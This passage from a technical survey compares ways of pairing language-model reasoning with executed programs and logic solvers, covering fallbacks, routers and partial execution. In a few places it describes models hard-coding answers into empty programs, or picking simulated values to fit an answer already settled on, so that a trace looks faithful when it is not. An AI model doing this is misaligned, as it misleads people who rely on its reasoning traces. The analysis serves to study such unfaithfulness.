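Repair changes only formulas that had failed, so the repaired formulas should be compared with the fallback that would otherwise have answered. The slight falls for GPT-4 therefore don't mean that repair did harm. By arithmetic, about 53% of its repaired AR-LSAT formulas gave the right answer, well above the fallback's 35%. On FOLIO, both the repaired formulas and the fallback were right about 73% of the time. Repair gained almost no accuracy there, but it brought roughly a dozen of the 204 answers under the guarantee. Both estimates rest on fewer than 20 questions.

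Over three rounds of repair on FOLIO, the share of formulas that ran kept rising, but accuracy levelled off. *Logic-LM* explains this by distinguishing valid formulas, which the solver accepts, from correct ones, which represent the problem accurately. Error messages only help the model make formulas valid.

### Programs first and text second in MAmmoTH

In *MAmmoTH*, Yue, Qu and colleagues (2023) applied the same rule to mathematics. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 260,000 worked solutions, some in ordinary language and some as Python programs, so that one model could write either. The model writes text by default and writes a program when prompted to.

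Programs generally did better on questions that called for a number and worse on commonsense reasoning, formal logic and abstract algebra, particularly where Python had no ready-made function for the task. Yue and colleagues therefore had the model try a program first and answer in text if the program didn't run. They report that this significantly improved overall performance. Their 34-billion-parameter model reached 43.6% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, slightly above the 42.5% they list for GPT-4 using chain-of-thought. That score combines program and text answers, so it doesn't show how many of the correct answers came from code.

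Other papers adopted the rule but worded it slightly differently. In *Dual Instruction Tuning with Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), the model switches to text when its program produces no result. *How Do Humans Write Code?* (2024) describes the trigger as a syntax error. These conditions differ because a program with valid syntax can still divide by zero or print nothing. Under either condition, the system accepts a wrong answer if the program prints one.

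This matters most for the abstract questions that MAmmoTH's programs handled poorly. For example, a model deciding whether a property holds for every whole number could write a loop that tests only the first thousand. The loop would run and print `True`, so the system would never fall back to the text method, even though that method suits the question better.

If MAmmoTH's answer to a multiple-choice question matches none of the options, Yue and colleagues prompt the model to pick the closest one. The model then makes the final choice itself, as in the train problem.

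### Formulas that run but are wrong

Logic-LM's results on PrOntoQA, another of its datasets, show that an error-based trigger can miss many wrong answers. The problems concern invented creatures and consist of short rules, such as "each jompus is a zumpus", that the solver must chain together over five steps. All of GPT-4's formulas for these problems ran without errors, so the fallback was never used. Logic-LM scored 83.2%, while chain-of-thought alone scored 98.79%. The chain-of-thought fallback would have correctly answered most of the roughly 84 questions that Logic-LM got wrong, but no error occurred to trigger it.

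*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* includes some translations of this kind by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One problem places five birds in a row. The raven is second from the right and to the left of the hummingbird, the hawk is to the left of the owl, and the cardinal is to the left of the hawk. The question is which bird is second from the left. The model translated every clue correctly but wrote position 1 instead of position 2 in the query. The solver therefore returned the cardinal, but the correct answer is the hawk.

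In a PrOntoQA problem, the same model wrote that the category "jompus" is small instead of writing that each jompus is small. The solver therefore could not infer anything about Alex, who is a jompus, and returned "unknown". The question allowed only true or false, so simply checking the answer against the options would have caught this error, but it would not catch the one in the cardinal example.

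How often a model writes a wrong formula depends heavily on the language it uses. Beiser and Penz had GPT-4o-mini translate the same problems into several formal languages, with no fallback. These included the format used by Logic-LM and answer set programming (ASP), a language of facts and if-then rules. They tested ASP both with explanatory comments and with the meaningful names replaced by `p1`, `p2` and so on.

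| Dataset and format | Formulas that ran | Accuracy when they ran | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, Logic-LM's format | 100.0% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| PrOntoQA, ASP with comments | 97.0% | 98.6% | 95.6% |
| ProofWriter, ASP with names removed | 95.3% | 51.6% | 49.2% |
| ProofWriter, ASP with comments | 90.2% | 77.5% | 69.8% |

For both datasets, the format in the table that ran more often was also wrong more often. Choosing a language by its execution rate would therefore mean picking the worse one and using the fallback less often. On ProofWriter, none of the formulas in Logic-LM's format ran, so with a free-form fallback that system would have answered every question with plain chain-of-thought. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) leaves out backup strategies so that its scores reflect the formal language alone.

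Forcing the model to write valid formulas can cause a similar problem. In *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, Michael Chen (2025) blocked the model from producing symbols that the formal language's grammar didn't allow. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge, this reduced the share of questions with no answer from 17.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 54.5% but stayed below chain-of-thought's 60.6%. Chen attributes the remaining gap mostly to formulas that run but misrepresent their sentences, such as when one formula gives a date as "1519" and another gives it as "16th century".

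The constrained system also used a different model for translation, so the comparison isn't clean and allows only a rough calculation. If chain-of-thought had answered the failed questions as accurately as it answered the rest, the unconstrained system would have scored about 59% and the constrained one about 55%. Nearly eliminating the errors would have left the fallback with almost nothing to answer and lowered the score by around four points. Invalid formulas are still undesirable. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025), for example, they remain the main source of error for smaller models. But a design that makes more formulas run needs some other way to find the wrong ones.

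### Tolerating a faulty translation

SSR, the system in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, tries to get an answer from the solver even when the translation is imperfect. It replaces each malformed expression with the constant "true", which adds no information. If it replaces more than one, or if the query itself is malformed, it falls back to chain-of-thought.

Otherwise the solver tests each possible answer against the facts. If exactly one answer is consistent with them, SSR returns it. If none is, the facts contradict each other, and SSR looks for the most trustworthy set of facts that doesn't. It gives each fact φ the weight

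*w*(φ) = exp(−*H*(φ))

where *H* measures how uncertain the model was while writing that fact. For each possible answer, SSR finds the consistent subset of facts with the greatest total weight, and it returns the answer whose subset weighs most. If several answers are consistent, it searches for a missing fact that would decide between them and has the language model judge whether the problem or common sense supports that fact.

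The solver still checks the result at each stage, but the formula it checks may differ from the one the model first wrote. SSR may have replaced or discarded a fact, or the model may have added one later. The answer follows from this altered formula, so the solver's guarantee is useful only if the reader can see the changes.

SSR's evaluation also counts right and wrong answers separately for the solver and the fallback, so there is no need to infer the split as with Logic-LM. These are the counts for Qwen2.5-7B on about 200 problems per dataset, with percentages by arithmetic:

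| Dataset | Right by solver | Right by fallback | Share of correct answers from the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 194 of 198 (98%) | 1 of 2 | 99% |
| ProofWriter | 149 of 158 (94%) | 23 of 42 (55%) | 87% |
| LogicalDeduction | 124 of 152 (82%) | 26 of 48 (54%) | 83% |
| FOLIO | 74 of 93 (80%) | 63 of 106 (59%) | 54% |

(The FOLIO counts add up to 199 and imply an accuracy of 69%, but the main results give 64.6%, so that row is less certain.)

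The solver probably scores higher than the fallback partly because it handles easier problems, though the paper treats the difference as evidence that formal verification works. Chain-of-thought alone scored 58.1% on all the ProofWriter problems and 63.2% on all the LogicalDeduction problems, more than the fallback scored on its share of either. The paper notes that problems the model can't translate also tend to be harder for it to solve. A fallback's accuracy may therefore be lower than a general test of free-form reasoning would suggest.

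Of the 145 wrong answers in these counts, 60 came from the solver. SSR reduces the damage from faulty translations, but a mistranslated query can still get through, as the bird problem shows. Removing the screen for malformed expressions lowered accuracy on FOLIO from 64.5% to 48.0%. Weighting the facts by the model's uncertainty added at most 1.5 points on any dataset.

The same evaluation reran Logic-LM with newer models. On PrOntoQA, it still trailed chain-of-thought with GPT-4o (88.5% against 94.5%) and DeepSeek-R1 (92.0% against 96.0%). With GPT-5.4, however, it scored 100%, against 98.5% for chain-of-thought, so better translation seems to have solved the problem on these artificial sentences. FOLIO is harder to translate, and even SSR with GPT-5.4 reached only 78.1% there. The evaluation limited every method to 1,000 output tokens, which may have held back free-form reasoning more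 than the formal methods.

### Responding to doubt about the translation

SSR falls back when a translation looks malformed. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) presents Semantic Self-Verification, which tests whether a formula that runs also has the right meaning. For each condition in a problem, the model writes one concrete example that satisfies the condition and one that breaks it. The solver then checks that the formula allows the first and rules out the second.

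One AR-LSAT problem requires that a technician called Stacy repair no type of machine that her colleague Yolanda repairs. Suppose the model's formula requires only that there be *some* type of machine they don't both repair. The formula runs without error, but it allows the model's bad example, in which both repair televisions, because they might not both repair radios. A correct formula would rule that example out, so checking the example reveals the mistake.

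The system marks an answer as verified if every condition passes, along with some general checks for problems such as statements that are true whatever the facts. With GPT-4, it verified 21.7% of its answers on AR-LSAT, and 94% of those were right, rising to 100% after Raza and Milic-Frayling corrected errors in the dataset. On ProofWriter, it verified 75.2% of its answers, and 98.7% of those were right before corrections and 100% after. Overall accuracy on AR-LSAT was 71.3%, compared with 43.0% for Logic-LM, although trying several translations of each problem must account for some of that gain.

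A verified answer has no stronger guarantee by construction than other solver answers. The model can repeat a misreading in both the formula and the examples, just as it can across the samples in LINC's majority vote. Raza and Milic-Frayling acknowledge that no check of this kind can prove a translation correct, because ordinary language is often ambiguous. Their check does provide strong evidence about the translation, which the solver's guarantee doesn't cover.

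When a check fails, the system returns the best answer it got from the solver and marks it as unverified. It uses chain-of-thought only if it has no program that runs. The results support this choice. On AR-LSAT, the unverified answers had a calculated accuracy of about 65%, while free-form reasoning got 35.1% of the whole set right. On PrOntoQA, all of the system's answers were right, although it verified only 66% of them. Switching to free-form reasoning whenever a check failed would have given up the guarantee on a third of those answers without improving accuracy.

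However, the mark has only two values, so "unverified" covers both answers the solver derived from a doubtful formula and answers from free-form reasoning. A reader who wants to check an answer needs to know which kind it is, because only the solver's answers have a formula to compare with the problem.

A fallback can also be limited to the part of a translation that failed. *SatIR* (2026) matches patients with clinical trials by translating each trial's requirements into logic. After the solver accepts a requirement, SatIR checks it for changes of meaning, such as a reversed "not" or a missing qualifier. If a requirement still can't be translated reliably after several attempts, SatIR may weaken or skip that requirement alone, and it records the change. The match still follows from the remaining requirements, and a doctor can check the skipped one by hand. SSR, by contrast, discards every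 translated fact when it falls back, which its paper lists as a limitation.

*ATA* (2025) reduces the need for a fallback by translating a set of rules, such as terms and conditions, once in advance. A human expert can correct that translation before anyone relies on it. This suits cases where many questions share the same rules, but the model still has to translate each new claim.

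## Choosing between a program and a free-form answer for each problem

If a system switches to free text only when a program fails with an error, it keeps the answer from any program that runs, even when free text would have done better. A system can instead use a router, which decides for each problem whether to take the answer from a program or from free text. Some routers compare two finished solutions, while others choose a method before the model starts solving the problem.

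### Solving both ways and choosing afterwards

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning*, had a model solve each question twice, once by chain-of-thought and once by writing a PAL-style program. If the two answers matched, the system returned that answer. If they differed, the model received both solutions as a multiple-choice question, picked the one it judged correct and wrote a short explanation.

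In the bakery problem, the free-form answer was 62 and the program returned 74, so this system would ask the model to choose. The prompt would include the free-form steps and their answer, but it would include the program's code without its result. Zhao and colleagues included the result only for the Llama 2 models they tested. To choose correctly, the model would have to detect that the free-form steps subtract the returned loaves.

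On GSM8K, Codex got 64.4% of the questions right in free text and 71.5% with programs. Picking the right solution whenever there was one would have given 81.5%. It follows that both methods were right on 54.4% of the questions (64.4 + 71.5 − 81.5) and exactly one was right on 27.1%. Codex chose correctly in 74.8% of the cases where exactly one was right, so the accuracy of the whole system was

54.4% + 0.748 × 27.1% ≈ 74.7%

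This matches the reported score and is 3.2 points better than using programs alone. The model chose correctly three times in four, but its choices help only if they beat always picking the program. On 17.1% of the questions only the program was right, and on 10.0% only the text was, so always picking the program would have been correct in 63% of the cases where exactly one was right.

These results date from February and March 2023, when Zhao and colleagues ran Codex. By the middle of that year, GPT-4 already scored 94.6% on GSM8K in free text and 94.0% with programs. A perfect choice between the two would have added only 2.5 points, and GPT-4's own choices added 1.0. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts GSM8K among the "shallow reasoning problems" that language models already handle well. The Codex figures still show how selection works, but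 not how much a current model would gain from it.

### When a choice improves accuracy

Zhao and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives the error rate of any system that chooses between two methods. Method 1 is the one with the lower error rate overall, err<sub>1</sub>. The error rate of the combined system is

err = err<sub>1</sub> − E<sub>x</sub>[ |*R*(*x*)| × (ρ<sub>x</sub> − 1{*R*(*x*) < 0}) ]

Here *R*(*x*) is method 2's probability of answering question *x* correctly minus method 1's, and ρ<sub>x</sub> is the probability that the selector picks whichever method is more accurate on *x*. 1{*R*(*x*) < 0} equals 1 if method 1 is more accurate on *x* and 0 otherwise. E<sub>x</sub> is the average over all questions.

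One way to read the formula is to treat method 1 as the default. Accuracy then changes only when the selector picks method 2, by *R*(*x*). When method 2 is better on a question, the selector picks it with probability ρ<sub>x</sub>, for an average gain of |*R*(*x*)| × ρ<sub>x</sub>. When method 1 is better, the selector wrongly picks method 2 with probability 1 − ρ<sub>x</sub>, for an average loss of |*R*(*x*)| × (1 − ρ<sub>x</sub>).

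For Codex, method 1 is the program. *R*(*x*) is +1 on the 10.0% of questions that only the text got right, −1 on the 17.1% that only the program got right, and 0 elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues also report how often Codex chose the text, which puts ρ<sub>x</sub> at about 39% for the questions only the text got right and 96% for those only the program got right. The system therefore gained about 3.9 points by switching to a correct text answer and lost about 0.8 by abandoning a correct program.

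If two methods fail on the same problems, *R*(*x*) is near zero everywhere and choosing between them can't help much. Text and programs tend to fail on different problems. Zhao and colleagues examined 100 GSM8K questions that ChatGPT got right with only one of the two methods. ChatGPT was better at calculation and at breaking a problem into parts when it wrote programs, and better at understanding the wording and reasoning backwards from a result when it wrote free text.

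Replacing the program with a second chain-of-thought, sampled with slightly more randomness, lowered ChatGPT's rate of correct choices from 60.4% to 52.2% and the gain from 1.8 points to zero. Always choosing correctly would still have added 7.5 points, close to the 8.6 possible with a program. But two runs of nearly the same method probably differ largely by chance, so ChatGPT had little basis for choosing between them.

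Zhao and colleagues prove that a selector can in principle help even if it usually picks the worse method. Suppose that on 10 questions out of 100 the text is certain to be right and the program certain to be wrong, while on the other 90 the program is 12 percentage points more likely to be right. A selector that picks the text on all 10 and on 72 of the 90 makes the better choice only 28 times. Compared with always using the program, it still gains 10 correct answers and loses about 8.6 on average (72 × 0.12), because each wrong choice lowers the chance of a correct answer by just 12 percentage points. In Codex's results, each wrong choice between a right and a wrong answer lost a whole question, so the selector had to choose correctly at least 63% of the time to help.

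### The effect of listing one option first

Codex's choices depended heavily on the order in which the two solutions appeared. The table covers GSM8K, and its first two rows include only questions that exactly one method got right.

| Codex on GSM8K | Program listed first | Text listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the text | 17.3% | 71.9% |
| Chose correctly | 75.0% | 56.7% |
| Accuracy of the whole system | 74.7% | 69.9% |
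| Share of correct answers that a program produced (arithmetic) | 95% | 87% |

Listing the free-form answer before the program lowered Codex's accuracy by 4.8 points, making the system less accurate than programs alone. The main results use whichever order scored higher on GSM8K for each of Codex, ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they somewhat overstate the system's performance. Averaged over the two orders, Codex's gain over programs alone is about 0.8 points instead of 3.2.

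The newer models were also biased toward the first option, but less strongly. ChatGPT chose the free-form answer 89.9% of the time when it came first and 79.7% when it came second. For GPT-4, the figures were 60.3% and 53.4%.

The explanation a model gives for its choice is a poor guide to what caused the choice. Codex must have switched its choice on more than half of the questions in the table's first row when only the order of the two solutions changed, so the solutions' merits can't explain the switches. It also chose about equally well whether or not it wrote an explanation (74.2% and 74.9%).

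### What the guarantee covers after a choice

If the model chooses the program, the answer still follows from the program by construction, but the choice itself is free-form judgement. Someone who wants to know why the bakery system returned 74 and not 62 can read the program to see where 74 came from, but has only the model's explanation for why it rejected 62. Bypass is also possible, because a model that has already settled on an answer can pick the solution that gives that answer. Hiding the program's result from the model makes this harder, but a capable model can often predict what a short program will return.

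When the two methods agree, the system doesn't have to choose. The program computed the returned answer, so the full guarantee applies. When the program was listed first, about 95% of Codex's correct answers came from a program, counting both these cases and those where the system chose the program. The comparable share for Logic-LM with GPT-4 on AR-LSAT was 45%, although those problems are much harder to translate.

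Zhao and colleagues also ran the whole procedure several times and took the most common answer. Five runs raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 82.6% to 88.2%. That answer may come from a program in some runs and from text in others, so the guarantee would apply only if the system kept a program that produced the answer.

### Routing before solving

Solving every problem with both a program and a free-form answer takes a lot of compute. A router avoids the second solution by choosing a method beforehand, based only on the question. Its choice can't depend on the answer a program gives, because no program has been written yet.

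*Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 14 tasks in mathematics, logic and planning. In one, the model first rated its confidence in solving the task by code and by text, then used the method it rated higher. In the other, the model solved the task both ways and combined the two solutions into a final answer. For the scores below, each result was divided by the best result that any method achieved on that task.

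| Method | Average of six models | GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text only | 73.9 | 79.9 | 68.0 |
| Programs only | 77.2 | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| Solving both ways, then combining | 79.5 | 88.1 | 73.6 |
| Choosing beforehand by confidence | 69.4 | 86.9 | 49.0 |

With GPT-4o, choosing beforehand did nearly as well as solving every problem twice, but with Mixtral, a small open model, it did about 20 points worse than always writing a program. Combining the two solutions was the best method on average, but it gives a weaker guarantee than Zhao and colleagues' selection, because the model writes the merged answer and could return one that neither solution produced.

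Even GPT-4o's confidence was an unreliable guide to when it needed code. With OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which lets a model run Python, it multiplied small numbers correctly in text and very large ones correctly in code. It made its errors on numbers in between, which it was confident enough to multiply in text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini ran code for all but the simplest multiplications and got every answer right.

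In the later *CodeSteer* study, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to direct GPT-4o on 37 symbolic tasks, such as Sudoku and arithmetic puzzles. A version that chose code or text once scored 77.9 on the same kind of relative scale, compared with 69.6 for programs only and 52.1 for text only. Solving each problem both ways and combining the results scored 63.1, and fine-tuning the small model to combine them didn't help (62.4).

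Routing beforehand lost in the 2024 comparison but won in the 2025 one. The most likely reason is training, since the 2024 router relied on a model's untrained estimate of its own ability. The tasks also differed, and many of the 37 in *CodeSteer* strongly favour code, which makes it easier to learn to choose well. Chen and colleagues suggest that combining solutions was too hard for the small model to learn because each task has its own characteristics.

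The full CodeSteer system chooses a method at the start and then reviews the result. For up to five rounds, the guiding model reads GPT-4o's current answer and either accepts it, prompts it for better code or switches method. It can also have GPT-4o write and run a program that checks the answer. The system scored 86.4 overall and 81.3 on the nine tasks not in its training. Without the checking program, the overall score fell to 75.0.

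Using a program to check an answer gives different assurance from using it to produce the answer. If a program confirms that a completed Sudoku grid obeys the rules, the grid is valid as long as the checking code is right, even if the model filled it in by free-form reasoning. But the check doesn't show how the model found the grid, so it doesn't make the reasoning faithful.

Other designs leave the choice to the model that solves the problem. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu et al., 2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B a code interpreter that it could use or ignore. Without training, the interpreter barely raised the model's average score on 37 test tasks, from 44.1% with text alone to 44.4%. Training on worked examples and then by trial and error raised the average to 72.4%, slightly above GPT-4o with its own interpreter (70.9%). The trained model can run code several times while working on one answer,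 so it is an agent as well as a router.

Two papers from 2025 apply the idea to mathematics. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* trains each model to choose the method that suits its own abilities, instead of having another model choose afterwards. *To Code or not to Code?* describes existing models for mathematics as rigid in their use of code and proposes adjusting when a model uses code as its reasoning improves during training.

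### Which problems suit a program

The *CodeSteer* results also show how widely tasks differ. The figures are GPT-4o's success rates in percent.

| Task | Text only | Programs only | One choice beforehand | Full CodeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying numbers | 8 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Working out dates | 88 | 72 | 86 | 87 |
| Logical deduction | 91 | 83 | 94 | 92 |
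| Rearranging stacks of blocks | 52 | 32 | 44 | 52 |
| Game of 24 | 23 | 11 | 43 | 93 |

Programs did best where a short, exact procedure solves the whole problem, as with multiplication and Sudoku. Text did better on dates and logical deduction, which depend largely on interpreting the wording. GPT-4o did worse with programs on rearranging blocks, even though this is a search problem that seems well suited to code. In the 2024 study, Chen and colleagues attribute results like this to the difficulty of writing code that correctly handles the constraints, the search and the simulation of each move.

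In the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, the result depends on the kind of program the model writes. Given 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-4o-mini guessed expressions and used code only to check them. One guess, (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, comes to 25, and the next, (6 × 4) − (12 − 1), comes to 13. GPT-3.5 instead wrote a program that searched through arrangements of the numbers and operations, so the model didn't have to come up with the right expression itself. Such a search can find solutions such as 12 × 6 ÷ (4 − 1).

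*Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) makes a similar distinction between code that implements an algorithm and code used as a calculator. It attributes many failures to choosing the wrong kind of code rather than to weak reasoning. A router that chooses only between "code" and "text" can therefore correctly choose code and still get a useless program.

More recently, *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) also found executed code more accurate than free-form reasoning, on average across six models, on 1,113 problems from 40 algorithmic tasks. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* found that solvers help with weaker models and with problems that need repeated backtracking, such as hard logic puzzles. The right choice therefore depends on the model as well as the problem, so a router trained for one model may need retraining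 for its successor.

### Whether routers count or reward executed answers

The guarantee covers only answers that come from executed code, and their share can't be inferred from accuracy. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compares two models that both scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME competition and were within about a point of each other on two other sets of mathematics problems. GPT-OSS-120B ran code at least once on 99.7% of the problems, but MiniMax-M2.7 did so on only 66.4%. These figures count every problem where the model ran code, including any where the code didn't produce the answer.

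Some studies report more detail. The 2024 comparison by Chen and colleagues splits each result into right and wrong answers from code and from text, which is close to what a reader would need. *R1-Code-Interpreter* reports how many times the model ran code per answer, including answers for which it ran none. Neither breakdown shows whether the final answer follows from the code's output.

The training objectives encourage a model to use code only as far as it helps accuracy. CodeSteer's training gives a right answer in round *i* a score of 15 − *i* and a wrong one −*i*, so a right answer in round two scores 13 whether it came from a program or from text. R1-Code-Interpreter's model earns 1 point for a correct result and 0.1 for following the required format, and loses 0.1 if it takes more than six turns. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*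 (2026) also rewards correct solutions.

A model rewarded directly for executing code could easily solve the problem in free text and then write a program that only prints the answer. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o often wrote code that merely hard-coded an answer, even without such a reward. CodeSteer therefore includes a script that scores each program's complexity by checking for loops, searches and numerical operations. Removing the script lowered the system's overall score from 86.4 to 77.3.

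A complexity score can identify some empty programs, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. The five-line bakery program has no loop or search, so it would probably score low, even though its last line shows how the answer follows from the numbers in the question.

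## Programs in which the model simulates the lines that cannot run

A router gives a whole problem either to a program or to free text, which is awkward when the problem needs both. For example, counting the sarcastic remarks in an essay requires judging every sentence and then adding up the sarcastic ones. Python can't judge sarcasm, and a model working in text may miscount. In *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the model writes a single program for such problems. Python executes the lines it can run, and the model predicts the results of the rest.

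### How Chain of Code runs a program

The model first writes a program for the question. Wherever it needs a judgement, it can call a function that doesn't exist, such as `is_sarcastic`. The system then goes through the program line by line:

1. Python tries to run the line.
2. If the line runs, the system updates the program state, which is the current value of every variable.
3. If the line raises an error, the system sends the model the question, the earlier lines and the history of the program state, and the model writes the next state.
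4. The system loads that state into Python and goes on to the next line.

At the end, the system returns the value of a variable called `answer`. If the system can't recover from an error, the model writes the answer itself.

In one example, someone has an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums, and wants to know how many fruits that makes. Slightly simplified, the program is:

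```
items = {"orange": 1, "violin": 1, "peach": 2,
         "apple": 1, "pepper": 1, "plum": 3}
total = 0
for item in items:
    fruit = is_fruit(item)
    if fruit:
        total += items[item]
answer = total
```

Python stores the list, sets `total` to 0 and starts the loop with the orange. It then fails on `is_fruit`, which is undefined. The model writes `fruit = True`, Python resumes, and `total` becomes 1. The same exchange happens for each of the other items.

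| Item | `fruit`, simulated by the model | `total`, computed by Python |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | True | 1 |
| Violin | False | 1 |
| Peach | True | 3 |
| Apple | True | 4 |
| Pepper | False | 4 |
| Plum | True | 7 |

The answer is 7. A botanist would count the pepper as a fruit and get 8, and the table shows where the two answers differ.

The model simulates whole lines, so how it divides the program into lines affects what Python executes. Another of Li and colleagues' examples sets `answer` to 0, adds `is_sarcastic(...)` for the remark "you don't say", and then adds 1. The second line fails in Python, so the model writes the new state, `answer = 1`, doing that line's addition as well as judging the remark. The fruit program puts the judgement on its own line, so Python does all the addition.

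### Results on BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks that earlier language models found difficult, ranging from sorting words to recommending films. Li and colleagues ran most of their tests on it with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. They gave the model three worked examples, either from the same task as the question or from other tasks. The scores are average accuracies in percent.

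| Method | Examples from the same task | Examples from other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with no steps | 55 | 50 |
| Chain-of-thought | 72 | 55 |
| Chain of Code, line by line | 84 | 61 |
| Python only, with errors counted as wrong | 48 | 35 |
| Model simulates every line and writes each state | 63 | 49 |
| Model simulates the program and writes only the answer | 57 | 50 |

Neither Python nor simulation did well alone. Python failed on almost all the tasks that depend on understanding language, while the model was poor at calculation. On a task of long arithmetic expressions, running the code scored 100%, while full simulation scored 0% even when the model wrote out each state.

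Nearly all of Chain of Code's advantage over chain-of-thought came from tasks with a definite procedure, on which it averaged 95% against 71%. Both averaged 74% on the language tasks, even though Chain of Code had to express questions about things like sarcasm in Python. It did worse on some of these tasks, however. On Ruin Names, which asks for the funniest small change to a film or band name, Chain of Code scored 55% and chain-of-thought 70%.

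Chain of Code's advantage over chain-of-thought was also smaller when the examples came from other tasks, so that the model had to work out for itself how to turn the question into code. With a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained on code, the advantage disappeared, and both methods scored 47%. With GPT-4 and examples from the same task, Chain of Code scored 91% and chain-of-thought 88%, so the 12-point gain measured with a model from 2022 had shrunk to three points with a stronger model.

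### The guarantee and the question

Suppose the program *C* contains *k* simulated steps, and call the values the model supplies for them *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>k</sub>. The answer is then

*A* = run(*C*, *v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v*<sub>k</sub>)

as long as Python executes everything else. This is the partial guarantee: given the simulated values, the rest of the program's results follow. In the fruit example, a reader who accepts the six judgements and the quantities in the first line has to accept the 7.

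Faithful Chain-of-Thought had a similar formula, and its guarantee came from the absence of the question *Q* on the right-hand side. In Chain of Code, each simulated value has its own formula:

*v*<sub>i</sub> = model(*Q*, earlier lines, earlier states)

The model can see the question again when it simulates a line, so it could bypass the program. Suppose it has already settled on 8 fruits. When it gets to the pepper, the running total is 4 and only the three plums remain, so calling the pepper a fruit will produce 8. The trace would look normal, and since people disagree about whether a pepper is a fruit, a reader couldn't call the value wrong. Python would have executed every addition, but the model would have chosen its judgement about the pepper to fit the total.

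Li and colleagues measured accuracy, so their experiments can't show how often this happens. Their example programs do show that it could happen more easily in some simulated steps than in others.

One program answers a question about which of four films is most similar to *Batman*, *The Mask*, *The Fugitive* and *Pretty Woman*. The model simulates a function that gives each film's genre and year, and then `get_most_similar_movie`, which returns *The Lion King*. Python looks up the matching option and returns "(C)". Because the simulated function chooses the film, the faithfulness guarantee covers little more than looking up the letter.

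Another program decides which of two phrases has its adjectives in the right order: "small grey square cloth Japanese shoe" or "small square grey Japanese cloth shoe". It numbers the types of adjective in their usual English order, with size as 2, shape as 4, colour as 5, origin as 6 and material as 7. The model simulates the line that assigns a number to each adjective. If it classifies them correctly, the first phrase becomes 2, 5, 4, 7, 6 and the second becomes 2, 4, 5, 6, 7. Python then counts how many times the number rises from one adjective to the next, and picks the second phrase because it has four rises and the first has two. To steer this result, the model would have to misclassify a particular adjective, and a reader could easily spot an error such as classifying "grey" as a shape.

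The model can also simulate the last line of a program. To find the holiday that falls 314 days after Valentine's Day in 2024, the model supplies the starting date, Python adds the days and gets 24 December, and the model simulates `get_holiday` to return "Christmas Eve". Python did the difficult part, but the model still produced the final answer with the question in its input. The design doesn't determine whether Python or the model writes the final answer, so grading a mixed trace requires checking this for each program.

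### Simulating the whole program after an error

Li and colleagues also tried two simpler versions. In both, Python tries to run the entire program, and if any line fails, the model simulates all of it. Accuracy was 82% when the model wrote each state and 80% when it wrote only the answer, compared with 84% for going line by line. Li and colleagues call both versions reasonable alternatives because they are simpler and lose little accuracy.

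Designs lose much more of the faithfulness guarantee if a single undefined function makes the model simulate the whole program, including the lines Python could run. In the fruit example, the model would do the additions as well as the judgements and would write the 7 itself.

The per-task scores show that this happened on a large scale. Python alone scored 0% on 11 of the 23 tasks. On each of those 11, the whole-program fallback scored exactly the same as pure simulation because it had become pure simulation. Over all 23 tasks, Python alone averaged 48% and the fallback with states averaged 82%, so only about 59% of the fallback's correct answers came from execution, and the other 41% involved no executed step.

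Average accuracy on those 11 tasks works out to 72% for line-by-line execution, 70% for whole-program simulation and 72% for chain-of-thought. The drop from line-by-line execution to simulation is only two points because most of the tasks need judgements that the model has to make in either version, and the code around them is short enough to simulate without many mistakes. The adjective task is the main exception, at 98% line by line and 62% with whole-program simulation. On the other ten, whole-program simulation is slightly ahead on average. Line-by-line execution is worth using on tasks like these 11 mainly for the guarantee, since average accuracy gives a designer little reason to choose it.

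The model can't simulate the whole program as a fallback in every case. Li and colleagues used Chain of Code to control a robot arm that sorts rubbish. The model simulated `is_compostable`, but Python had to call the function that moves each object, because simulating that call wouldn't move the arm.

### Program Trace Prompting

*Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) presents Program Trace Prompting, a method that deliberately executes no code. It aims to produce free-form reasoning that researchers can break into parts. The prompt describes some functions and includes a few records of calls to them, but the model never sees any working code. It then writes a similar record for a new question.

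To judge whether "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is plausible, for example, the model simulates three function calls. It writes that `sport_for('Santi Cazorla')` returned soccer, that `sport_for('scored a touchdown.')` returned American football and rugby, and that `consistent_sports`, called with both results, returned False.

With one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, Cohen and Cohen's Program Trace Prompting averaged 86.4% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 85.5% for ordinary chain-of-thought. Several smaller models did clearly worse with it than with chain-of-thought. The stronger models lost little accuracy by writing steps as function calls, and the calls list the inputs to each step, which prose does not.

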